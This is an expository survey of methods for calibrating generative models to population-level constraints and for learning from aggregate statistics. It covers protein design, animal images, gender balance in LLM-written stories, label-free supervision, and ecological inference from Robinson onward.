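The first practical application used two models that design protein backbones, the chains whose folds give proteins their shape. Genie2 is a diffusion model with 15 million parameters. ESM3-open has 1.4 billion parameters and fills in hidden parts of a coded structure. Both models rarely produced proteins with many strands. The goal was to make their outputs match the mixture of helices and strands in natural proteins.

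CGM-relax met the constraints much more closely than the base models did. With all 99 constraints, it reduced the distance between the generated and natural mixtures by a factor of nearly five for Genie2 and about two for ESM3-open. CGM-reward could use only 15 constraints, because with 99 it could not estimate the coefficients. It reduced the distance by a factor of 2 for Genie2 and 1.6 for ESM3-open.

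Calibration also increased "design failures", structures that probably no real protein would fold into. To test a backbone, the researchers used one program to propose eight amino-acid sequences for it and another to predict how each would fold. They counted a failure if even the best prediction differed from the backbone by more than two ångströms, roughly the width of an atom. After calibration with CGM-relax, 14% of Genie2's structures failed, more than before. ESM3-open's failure rate was already high and increased slightly. On Genie2, CGM-relax improved variety more than CGM-reward but also produced more failures.

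A simpler way to get more varied proteins is to add randomness when generating them. Doubling Genie2's sampling noise increased variety, but 74% of the structures then failed. Raising ESM3-open's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely choices more common, led to a 97% failure rate. Calibration therefore increased variety with far fewer failures. Calibrating Genie2 took 48 hours on one high-end graphics processor, compared with about two hours for ESM3-open.

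### Animal images

The second application was to TarFlow, the image model that draws too many lions when asked for wildlife. The target was equal shares of six animals, and a commercial OpenAI model labelled each image. Smith and colleagues measured the error with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and target shares. CGM-relax reduced the error from 0.306 to 0.101. CGM-reward stayed close to the base model and did not reduce the error.

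| Label | Before | After CGM-relax |
|---|---|---|
| Lion | 35.9% | 22.5% |
| Leopard | 27.0% | 16.7% |
| Cheetah | 17.5% | 10.9% |
| Tiger | 12.6% | 8.5% |
| Wolf | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Fox | 2.6% | 15.7% |
| None of the six | almost none | 8.3% |

The target for each animal was 16.7% of images. Wolves and foxes, the two rarest animals, came close to it, but the share of tigers moved away from it. Smith and colleagues constrained every animal except cheetahs, which they left to fill the remaining sixth of the images because nearly every image from the base model showed one of the six animals. After training, cheetahs and images of none of the six together made up 19%. The five constraints were met equally well by either, and only the KL penalty discouraged the model from drawing something else.

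The images labelled "none" included cats and dogs, which are outside the wildlife category, and the calibrated model also produced more blends of several animals. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, rose from 15.9 to 21.0. The researchers had reweighted the real images to contain the six animals equally, so the new proportions don't fully explain the rise. An exact tilt would have changed only the proportions of the animals, so the extra blends and the cats and dogs are faults of the training.

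### Children's stories

Calibration worked best on the children's stories written by Gemma-2-9B-IT. The prompt named the main character's profession and already asked for male and female characters with roughly equal probabilities. This request reduced the gender imbalance, but much of it remained.

Smith and colleagues calibrated eight professions together by adding up the losses for the separate prompts. At each training step, the model wrote 64 stories for every profession, and a simple program identified the character's sex from pronouns, titles and first names. Training took 200 steps, or about 100,000 stories, and ran for six hours on one graphics processor. It changed only a small set of added parameters.

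Imbalance for each profession is the difference between the numbers of male and female characters, divided by their total. This measure excludes characters whose sex is unclear, so a model could not score well just by leaving every lawyer's sex unclear. CGM-relax removed up to 94% of the imbalance. With the same batch size and the same estimate of α, GDC removed about 81% and CGM-reward slightly more. GDC therefore left about three times as much imbalance as CGM-relax, although CGM-relax moved farther from the base model.

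The changes to the text were small. Even with the weakest KL penalty, the symmetrised divergence (the sum of the two KL directions) was below 1.7 nats per story, which averages to less than 0.01 nats per token. The researchers saw no loss of quality in the example stories they published, but did not report a separate quality test like the one for images.

They also generated stories about six professions that were not used in training. The stories became significantly more balanced for four of these professions and less balanced for the other two. Meeting a target for some prompts therefore does not guarantee meeting it for others, even when the prompts differ by a single word.

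### Matching a whole distribution

The methods so far match averages. A model that always generates proteins with 50% helix has the same average as one that generates proteins with no helix half the time and 100% helix the other half. The 99 cutoffs used for proteins could distinguish these models, but the number of cutoff combinations grows exponentially with the number of properties. Ten cutoffs for each of three properties give 1,000 combinations.

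Diamant and Trippe (2026), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Feature Distributions with MMD Finetuning*, replaced the list of averages with a single measure of distance between distributions, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts with a kernel k(y, y′), a function that measures how similar two outputs are. If y and y′ are features of generated outputs and z and z′ are features from the target set, then

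MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(y, z)] + E[k(z, z′)].

If the kernel is an ordinary product, MMD² is the squared difference between the two averages, the same penalty that CGM-relax uses. This is zero for the two protein models above. With the energy-distance kernel, k(u, v) = ½(|u| + |v| − |u − v|), MMD² is 0.25 for the same two models. With this kernel, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

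Training scores each output higher for resembling the target examples and lower for resembling the rest of its batch, and makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. The same molecule can therefore score well in one batch and poorly in another that contains many similar molecules. As in CGM-relax, the score measures a sample's contribution to the population, not its individual merit. The method also keeps a KL penalty, and the user must choose how to weight it against matching the target examples.

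The main test used 174 known antibiotics and a small model trained on 1.3 million drug-like molecules. Diamant and Trippe wanted the model's output to match the antibiotics in local chemical structure, which they represented as a long list of yes/no features. Training directly on the 174 molecules brought the output closer to the antibiotics, but many of the generated molecules were chemically invalid. The kernel method improved the match and increased the proportion of valid molecules. It also matched the antibiotics better than CGM-relax, which used only the average of each feature.

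The kernel method also needs less information than direct training, because it uses the measured features of the antibiotics and not the molecules themselves. The developer can choose which aspects to match, such as local structure or broad chemical properties, and the KL penalty keeps the rest close to the original model. But the method still depends on a collection of individual examples, whereas a constraint such as "half of the biographies are about women" can be written down without any.

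### Correcting a model without changing it

*Score Correction for Generative Models with Probabilistic Constraints*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, describes how DualScore works for diffusion and related models. These models generate an image by repeatedly moving a noisy version towards more probable images, and the "score" is the direction of each move. DualScore trains a second network that adds a correction to the score. The original model's parameters stay the same, so a developer can remove the correction later.

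DualScore still targets the distribution closest to the base model in KL divergence, but its constraints can involve randomness. The attribute can be a fixed function of the image or a noisy label, such as a demographic category that nobody can determine with certainty from a picture. The constraint sets the whole distribution of that label. The researchers found that simpler corrections can give incorrect results in this setting. They tested DualScore on artificial data, a statistical estimation problem and class proportions in images from pretrained models.

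### Choosing the group first

A tilt towards 50% women is equivalent to flipping a coin to choose the person's sex and then writing a biography to match. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) builds this coin flip into the language model. Each attribute has its own "steering token", which the model generates before its answer. One part of the training makes the probabilities of these tokens match the target shares. Another part rewards answers that agree with the token and penalises those that don't.

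This removes much of the difficulty GDC faced, because the share of women depends on the probability of one token, which the developer can read directly from the model instead of estimating from thousands of texts. The rest of the answer then has to be consistent with that token.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 39 occupations in Britain and the United States. Each model answered 100 separate prompts per occupation. Some targets came from real employment statistics and others were equal shares of sexes, races or sentiments. The table gives the average error across these settings. An error of 0.10 means the shares were off by ten percentage points on average. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a standard alignment method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

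| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.267 | 0.238 | 0.222 | 0.280 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 0.311 | 0.247 | 0.250 | 0.319 |
| DPO | 0.333 | 0.317 | 0.324 | 0.307 |
| Fine-tuning on answers in the target proportions | 0.135 | 0.102 | 0.131 | 0.142 |
| Steering tokens | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.116 | 0.103 |

Stating the target in the prompt increased the average error for all four models. Each answer comes from a separate conversation, so a model cannot see its earlier answers and balance new ones against them. It could meet the target only by choosing at random with the right probabilities.

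DPO did even worse when the target was equal shares of men and women. Its error was 0.500 for every model in both countries, the largest possible, which means that each occupation had become entirely male or entirely female. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to preference training tending to settle on a single best answer, but the objective alone does not explain it. If men and women are each preferred in half of the pairs, they should get equal rewards, and the ideal DPO solution keeps the starting model's proportions. Like the repeated sentence about journalism in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, the collapse probably arose during training.

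Most of the improvement came from simple fine-tuning on answers already in the right proportions. This method needs a collection of such answers, which Jiang and colleagues generated by requesting the required number for each attribute. Steering tokens, which use the same collection, reduced the remaining error by 11% to 37%. The part of training that sets the token probabilities mattered more in some settings than in others. Without it, the larger Qwen model's error on equal shares rose from 0.05 to 0.50 for British occupations, but only from 0.06 to 0.08 for American ones.

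Longer texts were much harder to control. When the models wrote "day in the life" stories, steering tokens made almost no difference to the balance of men and women. When the target was equal shares of men and women in American occupations, the larger Qwen model's error was 0.38 both before and after training. The method did work for the stories' sentiment, reducing the smaller Qwen model's error from 0.30 to 0.13. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's associations between sex and occupation become harder to override as the text gets longer.

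Smith and colleagues removed most of the imbalance in Gemma's stories, which were also longer than a single word. The two experiments used different models, prompts and ways of identifying a character's sex, so the results are not directly comparable. It may matter, though, that CGM computes its feature from the finished story, so a story about a male nurse counts as male regardless of which sex was more likely at the start. Steering tokens set the proportions before the story begins, so the proportions will be wrong if the stories don't match their tokens.

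For short answers, the steering method carried over well to new occupations with the Qwen models but less well with the Llama models. Jiang and colleagues trained the models on the British occupations and tested them on the American ones, most of which were new. When the target was equal shares, the Qwen models' errors were 0.050 and 0.061, about the same as on familiar occupations. The Llama models' errors were 0.134 and 0.120, higher than the 0.101 and 0.085 they had after plain fine-tuning on answers in the target proportions.

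## Can constraints alone teach a task that the model cannot yet do?

The models in the last section could already write biographies and draw animals, so training only had to change how often each kind of output appeared. It is harder to train a network that cannot do the task at all. For example, a developer might want a network to recognise printed letters, and have plenty of images but no correct answers for them. The developer does know some general facts about the correct answers, such as how common each letter is in English. Choosing the feasible model closest to the base model doesn't help here, because an untrained network's answers are arbitrary and not worth preserving.

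### Adding a statistic to the training objective

Mann and McCallum used such facts to supplement a small number of labels. Their method, generalized expectation criteria, adds a term to the training objective that compares a statistic of the classifier's predictions with a target value. In their experiments the statistic is the share of examples in each class. Apart from a standard penalty on large weights, training maximises

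log-likelihood of the labelled examples − λ · D(g‖ḡ).

Here g is the list of target shares, ḡ is the average of the classifier's predicted probabilities over the unlabelled examples, D is the KL divergence, and λ sets how much weight the target shares get.

A target for some examples can also improve predictions for others. McCallum, Mann and Druck (2007), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria*, give the example of someone who expects at least 70% of documents containing the word "ice" to be about ice hockey rather than baseball. Suppose many of these documents also contain "puck". Training then raises the weight of both words, and the classifier can recognise a hockey article that contains "puck" but not "ice".

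Mann and McCallum tested their classifier on predicting the local structure of proteins, with two classes and 83,000 unlabelled examples. With the target shares and two labels, one per class, it was right 57.08% of the time. Without the shares, the same kind of classifier scored 52.42% with two labels and 56.74% with 100. With 1,000 labels, the shares made almost no difference. They calculated the shares from the true labels of the whole data set, so the targets were more accurate than a developer's guess would be.

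The two labels also supplied information that the shares could not. If two classes are equally common, a classifier that always swaps them has the same average predictions as a correct one. McCallum and colleagues acknowledge that in most of their experiments many model settings satisfy the criteria equally well, so they combine the criteria with other objectives.

### Correcting the labels before training on them

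Posterior regularization, the method of Ganchev and colleagues, applies the constraint to a temporary set of label probabilities and then trains the model on those. It maximises

L(θ) − min D(q‖p_θ), with the minimum over all q in Q.

L(θ) is the log-likelihood of the data, p_θ is the model's current distribution over the unknown labels, and Q is the set of label distributions that meet the constraint. Training alternates between finding the q in Q that is closest to p_θ and adjusting the model to fit that q. The closest q is again an exponential tilt.

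Suppose the constraint is again at least one verb per sentence on average, and the model gives a probability of 0.2 to a labelling with two verbs and 0.8 to a labelling with none. The average is then 0.4. The tilt raises the first probability to 0.5, which brings the average to one. Fitting the model to these new probabilities also makes it more likely to label the same words as verbs in other sentences.

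Ganchev and colleagues used the method to build parsers, programs that work out which word each word in a sentence depends on. They had no parsed Bulgarian or Spanish sentences for training, but they had English translations and an English parser. If the parser linked two English words, they copied the link to the corresponding Bulgarian or Spanish words. The constraint required at least 90% of a sentence's copied links to appear in its parse, on average over the possible parses. As a baseline, they filled in the missing links at random and trained on the resulting parses as if they were correct.

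| Training with 10,000 sentences | Bulgarian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative parser, baseline | 63.8% | 67.6% |
| Discriminative parser, constraint | 66.9% | 70.6% |
| Generative parser, baseline | 66.5% | 68.2% |
| Generative parser, constraint | 67.8% | 69.5% |

Without any copied links, the generative parser attached at most 55.4% of words to the right word in Bulgarian and 41.7% in Spanish. Most of its improvement therefore came from the links, and the constraint added a little more by allowing some of them to be wrong. The links are also specific to each sentence, so they are closer to imperfect labels than to a general statement about Bulgarian.

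### Three experiments with no labels

In *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, Stewart and Ermon (2017) trained networks without labels and used labels only to score the results.

Stewart and Ermon trained their first network to find the height of a pillow in flight. They filmed 65 throws with a laptop webcam, which gave them 602 images. The network received one image at a time and produced one number. They fitted a parabola, with its curvature fixed by gravity, to the outputs for five consecutive frames and trained the network to bring its outputs closer to that parabola.

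On new images, the outputs had a correlation of 90.1% with the true heights, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on labels. Random outputs would have scored about 12.1%. The network trained on labels had a slightly easier task, because it predicted height in pixels and didn't have to allow for the pillow's distance from the camera.

Because the network processed each frame separately, it could not reproduce a memorised parabola and had to respond to something in the image that moved like a falling object. Gravity also fixes the scale. An object filmed ten times a second falls 9.8 centimetres further in each interval than in the one before. Doubling every height or giving the same height every time would break this rule, but adding a metre to every height would not. The network therefore learned the heights only up to an unknown constant, which does not affect the correlation.

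The second experiment tracked the horizontal position of a man walking past the camera, using 507 images of 11 walks. Over a short period he moved at a roughly constant speed, so five outputs should lie on a straight line. This rule is much weaker than the parabola, because a straight line stays straight when shifted or stretched. Giving every image the same position also satisfies the rule, and Stewart and Ermon found that, without further measures, the network always learned this constant answer.

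They added a reward for a large standard deviation among the five outputs. This reward alone would keep growing as the network spread its outputs further apart, so they also penalised outputs outside the range from 0 to 10. The network then reached a correlation of 95.4%, compared with 80.5% for one trained on labels.

This doesn't show that rules are better than labels. The network trained with labels scored 99.8% on its training images, which suggests that it had memorised them. Stewart and Ermon expect that a well-trained network with labels would be nearly perfect. They also shifted and rescaled the unlabelled network's outputs separately for each walk to fit the true positions before measuring the correlation.

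The third experiment used pictures containing up to four video-game characters: Peach, Mario, Yoshi and Bowser. Mario was present whenever Peach was, but sometimes appeared without her. Stewart and Ermon trained one network to detect Peach and another to detect Mario, using the rule that a "yes" for Peach requires a "yes" for Mario. The networks can satisfy this rule by both answering "yes" for every picture, or by never reporting Peach. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes the second kind of failure for rules of the form "P implies Q".

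Stewart and Ermon rewarded variation in each network's answers across a batch of 16 pictures, to prevent it from giving the same answer for every picture. They also encouraged the networks to use all three permitted combinations of answers about equally often. A third term required the same answer when they flipped a picture, which pushed the networks to respond to the characters rather than their positions. Training failed if they removed any of the three terms.

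The rule about Peach and Mario applies to each example separately, and the physics rules apply to each sequence of frames. Only the terms for variation and equal use are statistics of a group of outputs. In these experiments, the rules described what a correct answer looks like, and the group statistics stopped the network from giving the same answer to every input.

Even with the extra terms, the networks could give wrong answers that fit the rule just as well as the correct ones. The table shows two examples, with the answer for Peach first and the answer for Mario second.

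| In the picture | Correct | Wrong answers A | Wrong answers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no, no | no, yes | yes, yes |
| Mario only | no, yes | no, no | no, yes |
| Both | yes, yes | yes, yes | no, no |

Stewart and Ermon identified a case in which the Mario network outputs "yes" when the two characters are both present or both absent, which requires checking for both. They therefore designed each network to base its output on one small region of the picture, and prevented the Mario network from using the region where the other network had detected Peach.

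In B, the Peach network detects when Mario is missing and the Mario network detects when Peach is missing. Each network can do this from one region, so the design doesn't clearly rule out B. The trained networks still described the 128 test pictures correctly.

### Errors that more data cannot reveal

The shifted heights, the stretched positions and the false reports about Mario share a structure. Suppose f(x) is the correct output for x, and T is a change to the outputs that never breaks the constraint, such as adding a constant. Then T(f(x)) meets the constraint on every data set where f(x) does, so collecting more unlabelled data cannot show which is correct. Meeting the constraint is necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

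A developer can add another constraint that T breaks, or design the network so that it cannot compute T(f(x)). But such a transformation is easy to miss. In the walking experiment, replacing every position y with 10 − y reverses left and right, but the path stays straight and the standard deviation and permitted range don't change. Stewart and Ermon's scoring would not have revealed the reversal either, because the fitted rescaling could undo it.

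Constraints can also leave the names of categories undetermined. Ganchev and colleagues also trained part-of-speech programs without labels, using a constraint that each word should have only a few possible categories. These programs sort words into numbered categories, and renumbering the categories doesn't change how well the constraint is met. To measure accuracy, the researchers had to use tagged text to match each number with a name such as "noun".

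Researchers who combine neural networks with logical rules call such errors "reasoning shortcuts", and often study them with handwritten digits. In an example from *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a network learns to read digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4, and still get both sums right. Like population statistics, these sums don't determine the individual labels, although each sum describes one pair of images rather than a whole population.

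*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) counts the possible readings that satisfy a set of constraints. Suppose a network must give a different digit to each of four kinds of image, which show 0, 1, 2 and 3. The only other rules are that its readings of the 0 and the 3 must add up to 3, and so must its readings of the 1 and the 2. Either pair of images can receive the digits 0 and 3, in either order, while the other pair receives 1 and 2, also in either order. Eight readings therefore satisfy the rules, but only one is correct.

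If the developer also specifies that the image of a 1 means 1, two readings remain. (Takemura and colleagues give four, which is the count if two kinds of image may share a digit.) Specifying that the image of a 0 means 0 leaves only the correct reading.

Takemura and colleagues prove that determining whether a set of rules has only one solution is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Rules can exclude every swap of two digits and still allow a longer rotation, in which each digit takes the place of the next, so checking for swaps is not enough. In favourable cases, the number of labels needed to leave only one possible reading grows with the logarithm of the number of possible readings, but in the worst case the developer has to label every kind of image whose reading is still in doubt.

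When a constraint is ambiguous, adding a few labels often takes less effort than devising a better rule. If the only supervision is that two digits add up to 10, nine pairs are possible, and a network can satisfy the constraint by classifying every such pair as 8 and 2. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) resolves this ambiguity with one labelled image of each digit.

### Examples of valid outputs instead of written rules

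Some constraints are hard to write down. No simple formula describes how a person's hips, knees and feet move during a side kick, but a simulator can produce realistic examples. In *Adversarial Constraint Learning for Structured Prediction*, Ren, Stewart and colleagues (2018) used such examples in place of a rule. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the simulator's outputs from the main network's, while training the main network to make its outputs indistinguishable from the simulator's. The simulated movements were not matched to any particular video.

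The first test was to track a pendulum in a video of 170 images. The simulator produced regular swings lasting 10 to 14 frames, and the discriminator compared five frames at a time. On the test images, the main network's outputs had a correlation of 96.3% with the pendulum's true positions. A network trained with a handwritten rule scored 96.6%.

A discriminator that receives only outputs cannot detect whether they match their inputs, so the main network could satisfy it by producing a perfect swing unrelated to the video. Ren and colleagues prevented this by making the network predict the position from each frame separately, as Stewart and Ermon had done. Without access to the neighbouring frames, the network could produce a regular swing only by following the pendulum. It could still swap left and right, because the mirror image of a regular swing is also a regular swing.

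The second test was to locate six leg joints in videos of people jumping and kicking. Without labels, the network found the right shape for the legs but put it in slightly the wrong place. The people were not exactly centred in the picture, and moving all six joints by the same amount still gave a realistic pose. Ren and colleagues corrected this by labelling one of the 28 training groups, about 15 frames. The table shows the average share of joints that each network placed correctly to within one-tenth of the person's size.

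| Training | Joints in the right place |
|---|---|
| Simulated poses, no labels | 66% |
| One labelled group, no simulated poses | 52% |
| Simulated poses and one labelled group | 83% |
| All 28 groups labelled, no simulated poses | 93% |

The simulated poses provided information about what legs look like, which a network could not learn from only fifteen labelled frames. Those frames were enough for it to learn where a known shape should go.

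### Reading text from letter statistics

Liu, Chen and Deng (2017), in *Unsupervised Sequence Classification using Sequential Output Statistics*, came closest to teaching a task with aggregate statistics alone. Their classifier had to recognise 29 printed symbols: the lower-case letters, the space, the comma and the full stop. It was linear and used features from an existing image network, so it did not have to learn to process images from scratch.

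Liu and colleagues compare the task to breaking a cipher in which each letter stands for another. A codebreaker can count the letters in the secret message and match the counts to the frequencies of letters in ordinary text. For the classifier, the images play the part of the secret message. Training minimises

−Σ p(i, j) ln p̄(i, j),

where p(i, j) is the frequency of symbol i followed by symbol j in ordinary text, and p̄(i, j) is the expected frequency of that pair in the classifier's answers. The sum runs over all pairs of symbols. The researchers also tried frequencies of single symbols and of groups of three.

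| Training | Test error |
|---|---|
| Always answering "space" | 83.37% |
| Frequencies of single symbols | 71.83% |
| Frequencies of pairs | 10.93% |
| Frequencies of groups of three | 10.17% |
| Correct labels | 4.63% |

The frequencies in the table come from *New York Times* articles, not from the scanned documents. When Liu and colleagues used pair frequencies from text similar to the documents, the error fell slightly, to 9.59%.

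Single-symbol frequencies are weak constraints because they fix only the size of each class. About one symbol in six is a space, so a classifier can label any sixth of the images as spaces and still match that frequency. Pair frequencies also constrain which symbols appear next to each other. If the classifier mistakes every "h" for an "n", then "th" becomes "tn", which is rare in English. As in the video experiments, the classifier labels each image separately, so it cannot adjust a label to suit the letters around it. It can match the pair frequencies only by giving similar labels to similar shapes, and few wrong assignments of letters to shapes produce pairs that look like English.

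An earlier method used the same knowledge of English to give high scores to sequences of answers that would be likely in ordinary text, and trained the classifier to raise its average score. The trained classifier performed as badly as one that always answers "space". This is the same collapse that a fixed reward causes in a text generator. Liu and colleagues' objective prevents this because it becomes infinitely large if the classifier never produces a pair that occurs in English.

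The objective also needed a suitable training method. With ordinary training on small batches, the error was 83.09% for batches of 10 and 56.48% for batches of 10,000. The objective depends on the logarithm of a frequency across the whole data set, and the frequencies in a small batch give a biased estimate of that logarithm. Liu and colleagues achieved the low error rates with a primal-dual method that removes this bias.

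### When do the statistics determine the mapping?

Speech recognition poses the same problem on a larger scale. Many languages have recordings and written text but few transcribed recordings. *Unsupervised Speech Recognition via Segmental Empirical Output Distribution Matching* (2018) extended Liu and colleagues' approach to speech and did significantly better than an earlier adversarial method. In *Learning the joint distribution of two sequences* (2022), a model needed only five minutes of paired data to learn how the unpaired data correspond.

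*Sequence-Level Unsupervised Training in Speech Recognition* (Yang, Barkoczi and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions under which unpaired data can be enough in theory. The first is that each sound depends only on its own label, in the same way throughout the sequence. The second is that the labels are not interchangeable. To see why the second condition matters, suppose there are two labels, A and B, and a certain sound occurs with unknown probability a when the label is A and b when it is B.

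If text shows that 80% of first positions are A and 30% of second positions are A, then the sound's frequencies at the two positions are

0.8a + 0.2b and 0.3a + 0.7b.

If the frequencies in the recordings are 0.74 and 0.34, the only solution is a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, and finding it requires no labelled recordings. The positions work like separate groups with different known label shares. If 80% of labels were A at both positions, the two equations would be the same, and many values of a and b would fit. With more labels, a unique solution requires at least as many independent equations as labels; that is, the matrix of label shares must have full column rank.

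When both conditions hold, Yang and colleagues prove that the recogniser's error beyond the best achievable is at most

N² · ‖P⁺‖ · (difference between the model's distribution of sounds and the real one),

where N is the length of the sequence and ‖P⁺‖ grows as the labels become harder to tell apart. If either condition fails and nothing else constrains the model, it can match the sounds perfectly and still give wrong labels. *Unsupervised Speech Recognition at the Syllable Level* (2026) likewise describes the general problem as having no unique solution, but cites a proof that the mapping can be recovered if the syllable boundaries are known and the language meets mild conditions.

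The guarantee is weak for real speech. Yang and colleagues examined transcripts from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings, and found that the labels were barely distinguishable. The smallest singular value of the matrix, which would be zero if the labels were interchangeable, was about 0.0003. This makes the multiplier in the bound more than three million for a sequence of 100 sounds, so the bound can't rule out any errors unless the model's distribution of sounds matches the real one almost perfectly.

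## When do group-level statistics determine individual answers?

In the speech example, two positions were enough to find the unknown probabilities because the share of label A differed between them. Learning from label proportions applies the same idea to examples that come in groups, called bags. The training data include every example but give only the share of each label in each bag. The aim is still to train a classifier that labels each example correctly.

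An election analyst can find out who lives in a district and how the district voted, but not how any one person voted. Online advertising produces similar data. *Learning from Aggregate responses* (Javanmard, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an Apple system through which an advertiser might learn that 10% of the people who saw an advertisement installed the app, but not which people installed it.

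### Two bags of requests

Suppose a developer has two bags of requests that users sent to a language model. Every request is either medical or legal. The developer can read the requests but knows only what share of each bag the model refused.

| Bag | Medical | Legal | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 20% | 42% |

Let a be the share of medical requests that the model refuses, and b the share of legal ones. The 50/50 bag gives 0.5a + 0.5b = 0.30, so a + b = 60%. The model might refuse 60% of medical requests and no legal ones, or the reverse, or anything in between. The 80/20 bag gives 0.8a + 0.2b = 0.42. If the same two rates apply in both bags, the only solution is a = 50% and b = 10%.

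The refusal rates may differ between the bags, however. Perhaps both types of request were more alarming in the 80/20 bag, and the model refused 42% of each type there and 30% of each in the other bag. This fits the table just as well. If the bags are equally large, the overall refusal rates are then 37% for medical requests and 33% for legal ones, instead of 50% and 10%.

Even the correct rates would not determine individual answers. If the model refuses half of all medical requests, the developer cannot infer whether it refused a particular request just from knowing that the request is medical. A useful classifier needs finer distinctions, such as whether the request mentions a dose. Each distinction adds an unknown rate, and the developer needs another bag with a different mixture of requests to find it.

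### Robinson's warning

Social scientists call this problem ecological inference. The best-known warning about it is W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). Many studies at the time correlated statistics for areas, such as the percentage of immigrants and the crime rate, and drew conclusions about individuals. Robinson used individual answers from the 1930 US census to compare correlations across areas with correlations across individuals.

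| Correlation with illiteracy | Between individuals | Between states | Between nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The relationship between immigration and illiteracy across regions was the opposite of the one among individuals. About 9.9% of people born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States, but regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy overall.

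Robinson also gave a formula that connects the two correlations. Let r be the correlation between individuals, r_g the correlation between groups, and r_w the average correlation within groups. Then

r_g = [r − √(1 − η_X²) · √(1 − η_Y²) · r_w] / (η_X · η_Y),

where η_X and η_Y measure how strongly each trait clusters by group. Each is 0 if every group has the same share of the trait and 1 if the trait is present in everyone or no one in each group. Robinson showed that r_g can equal r only if the correlation within groups is at least as large as the overall one. He argued that this hardly ever happens in real areas, and answered the question of whether group correlations can replace individual ones with "They cannot."

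If people are assigned to groups at random, the correlation within groups is about the same as the overall one, and both traits cluster equally weakly. Substituting r_w = r and η_X = η_Y into the formula then gives r_g = r, so the group-level correlation matches the individual one. The error therefore comes from how people end up in groups, not from averaging alone.

### What the totals can rule out

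Three years after Robinson, Duncan and Davis worked out what group totals prove without any assumptions. If a bag has a share x of medical requests and the model refused a share t of the whole bag, the refusal rate for medical requests lies between

max(0, (t − (1 − x))/x) and min(1, t/x).

In the 80/20 bag, legal requests can account for at most 20 of the 42 percentage points refused. At least 22 points must therefore come from medical requests, so the model refused between 22/80 (27.5%) and 42/80 (52.5%) of them. Its refusal rate for legal requests could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. In the 50/50 bag, both rates lie between 0% and 60%.

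Robinson's figures for New England show the same contrast on a larger scale. The region had 6,702,000 residents aged ten or over, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. These totals alone put the illiteracy rate among white residents between 2.5% and 3.7%, and the true rate was 3.6%. Among Black residents it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the true rate was 5.3%. The bounds are narrow for a group that makes up nearly the whole bag and wide for a small minority. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) extends the bounds from yes/no traits to any quantity between 0 and 1, and proposes using the interval's width to measure how far group data could mislead.

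### Assuming constant rates

In 1953 Leo Goodman described the assumption that turns bounds into a single answer: the refusal rate for each type of request is the same in every bag. Under this assumption, all the bags lie on a straight line when refusal rate is plotted against the share of medical requests. For the two bags, extending the line to 100% medical requests gives a refusal rate of 50% for medical requests, and extending it to 0% gives 10% for other requests.

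Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, state a weaker condition that is enough when there are many bags. The rates may differ from bag to bag, as long as their expected values do not depend on the bag's size or mixture. Random variation then averages out, and ordinary regression recovers the average rates. They note that Goodman warned against making this kind of assumption.

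Their example is the 1968 US presidential election, in which the segregationist George Wallace won over a third of the vote in the former Confederate states. Counties with more Black residents gave Wallace fewer votes in South Carolina but more in North Carolina, where a straight line fitted to the county results would suggest that Black voters preferred him. But in a survey, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederacy said they had voted for him. In North Carolina, white voters' support for Wallace rose with the Black share of a county's population.

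A false assumption can be detected from the data only in some cases. If the model had refused 60% of the 80/20 bag, constant rates would require it to refuse 80% of medical requests and −20% of legal ones. *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods* gives a similarly impossible estimate, that 105% of voters split their vote between parties. But any refusal rate from 12% to 48% in the 80/20 bag gives possible values for a and b, so the observed 42% does not support the assumption.

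An analyst can make the assumption more plausible by comparing only bags that are alike in other ways, such as counties with similar geography and history. This helps only if the analyst has measured whatever causes the difference. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested several methods on elections with known individual answers, and all of the methods tended to exaggerate how differently racial groups voted. One reason was that Black voters in mostly Black neighbourhoods had too much influence on the estimates for Black voters overall. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) recommends that analysts routinely calculate how much their answer would change if the assumption were somewhat wrong.

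A weaker assumption can narrow the bounds without reducing them to a single number. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) assumes only the direction of an association. If the developer is sure that the model refuses medical requests at least as often as legal ones in each bag, the medical refusal rate must be between 30% and 60% in the 50/50 bag and between 42% and 52.5% in the 80/20 bag. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018) lets the rates change linearly with the mixture and also derives bounds. Its published version tests the approach on 8,430 data sets with known answers.

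### Why random bags help

Researchers can sometimes choose how to form the bags, for instance when a company groups its users' data to protect their privacy. *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Choi et al., 2023) shows that with random bags, researchers can estimate a classifier's error on individual examples without seeing any individual label.

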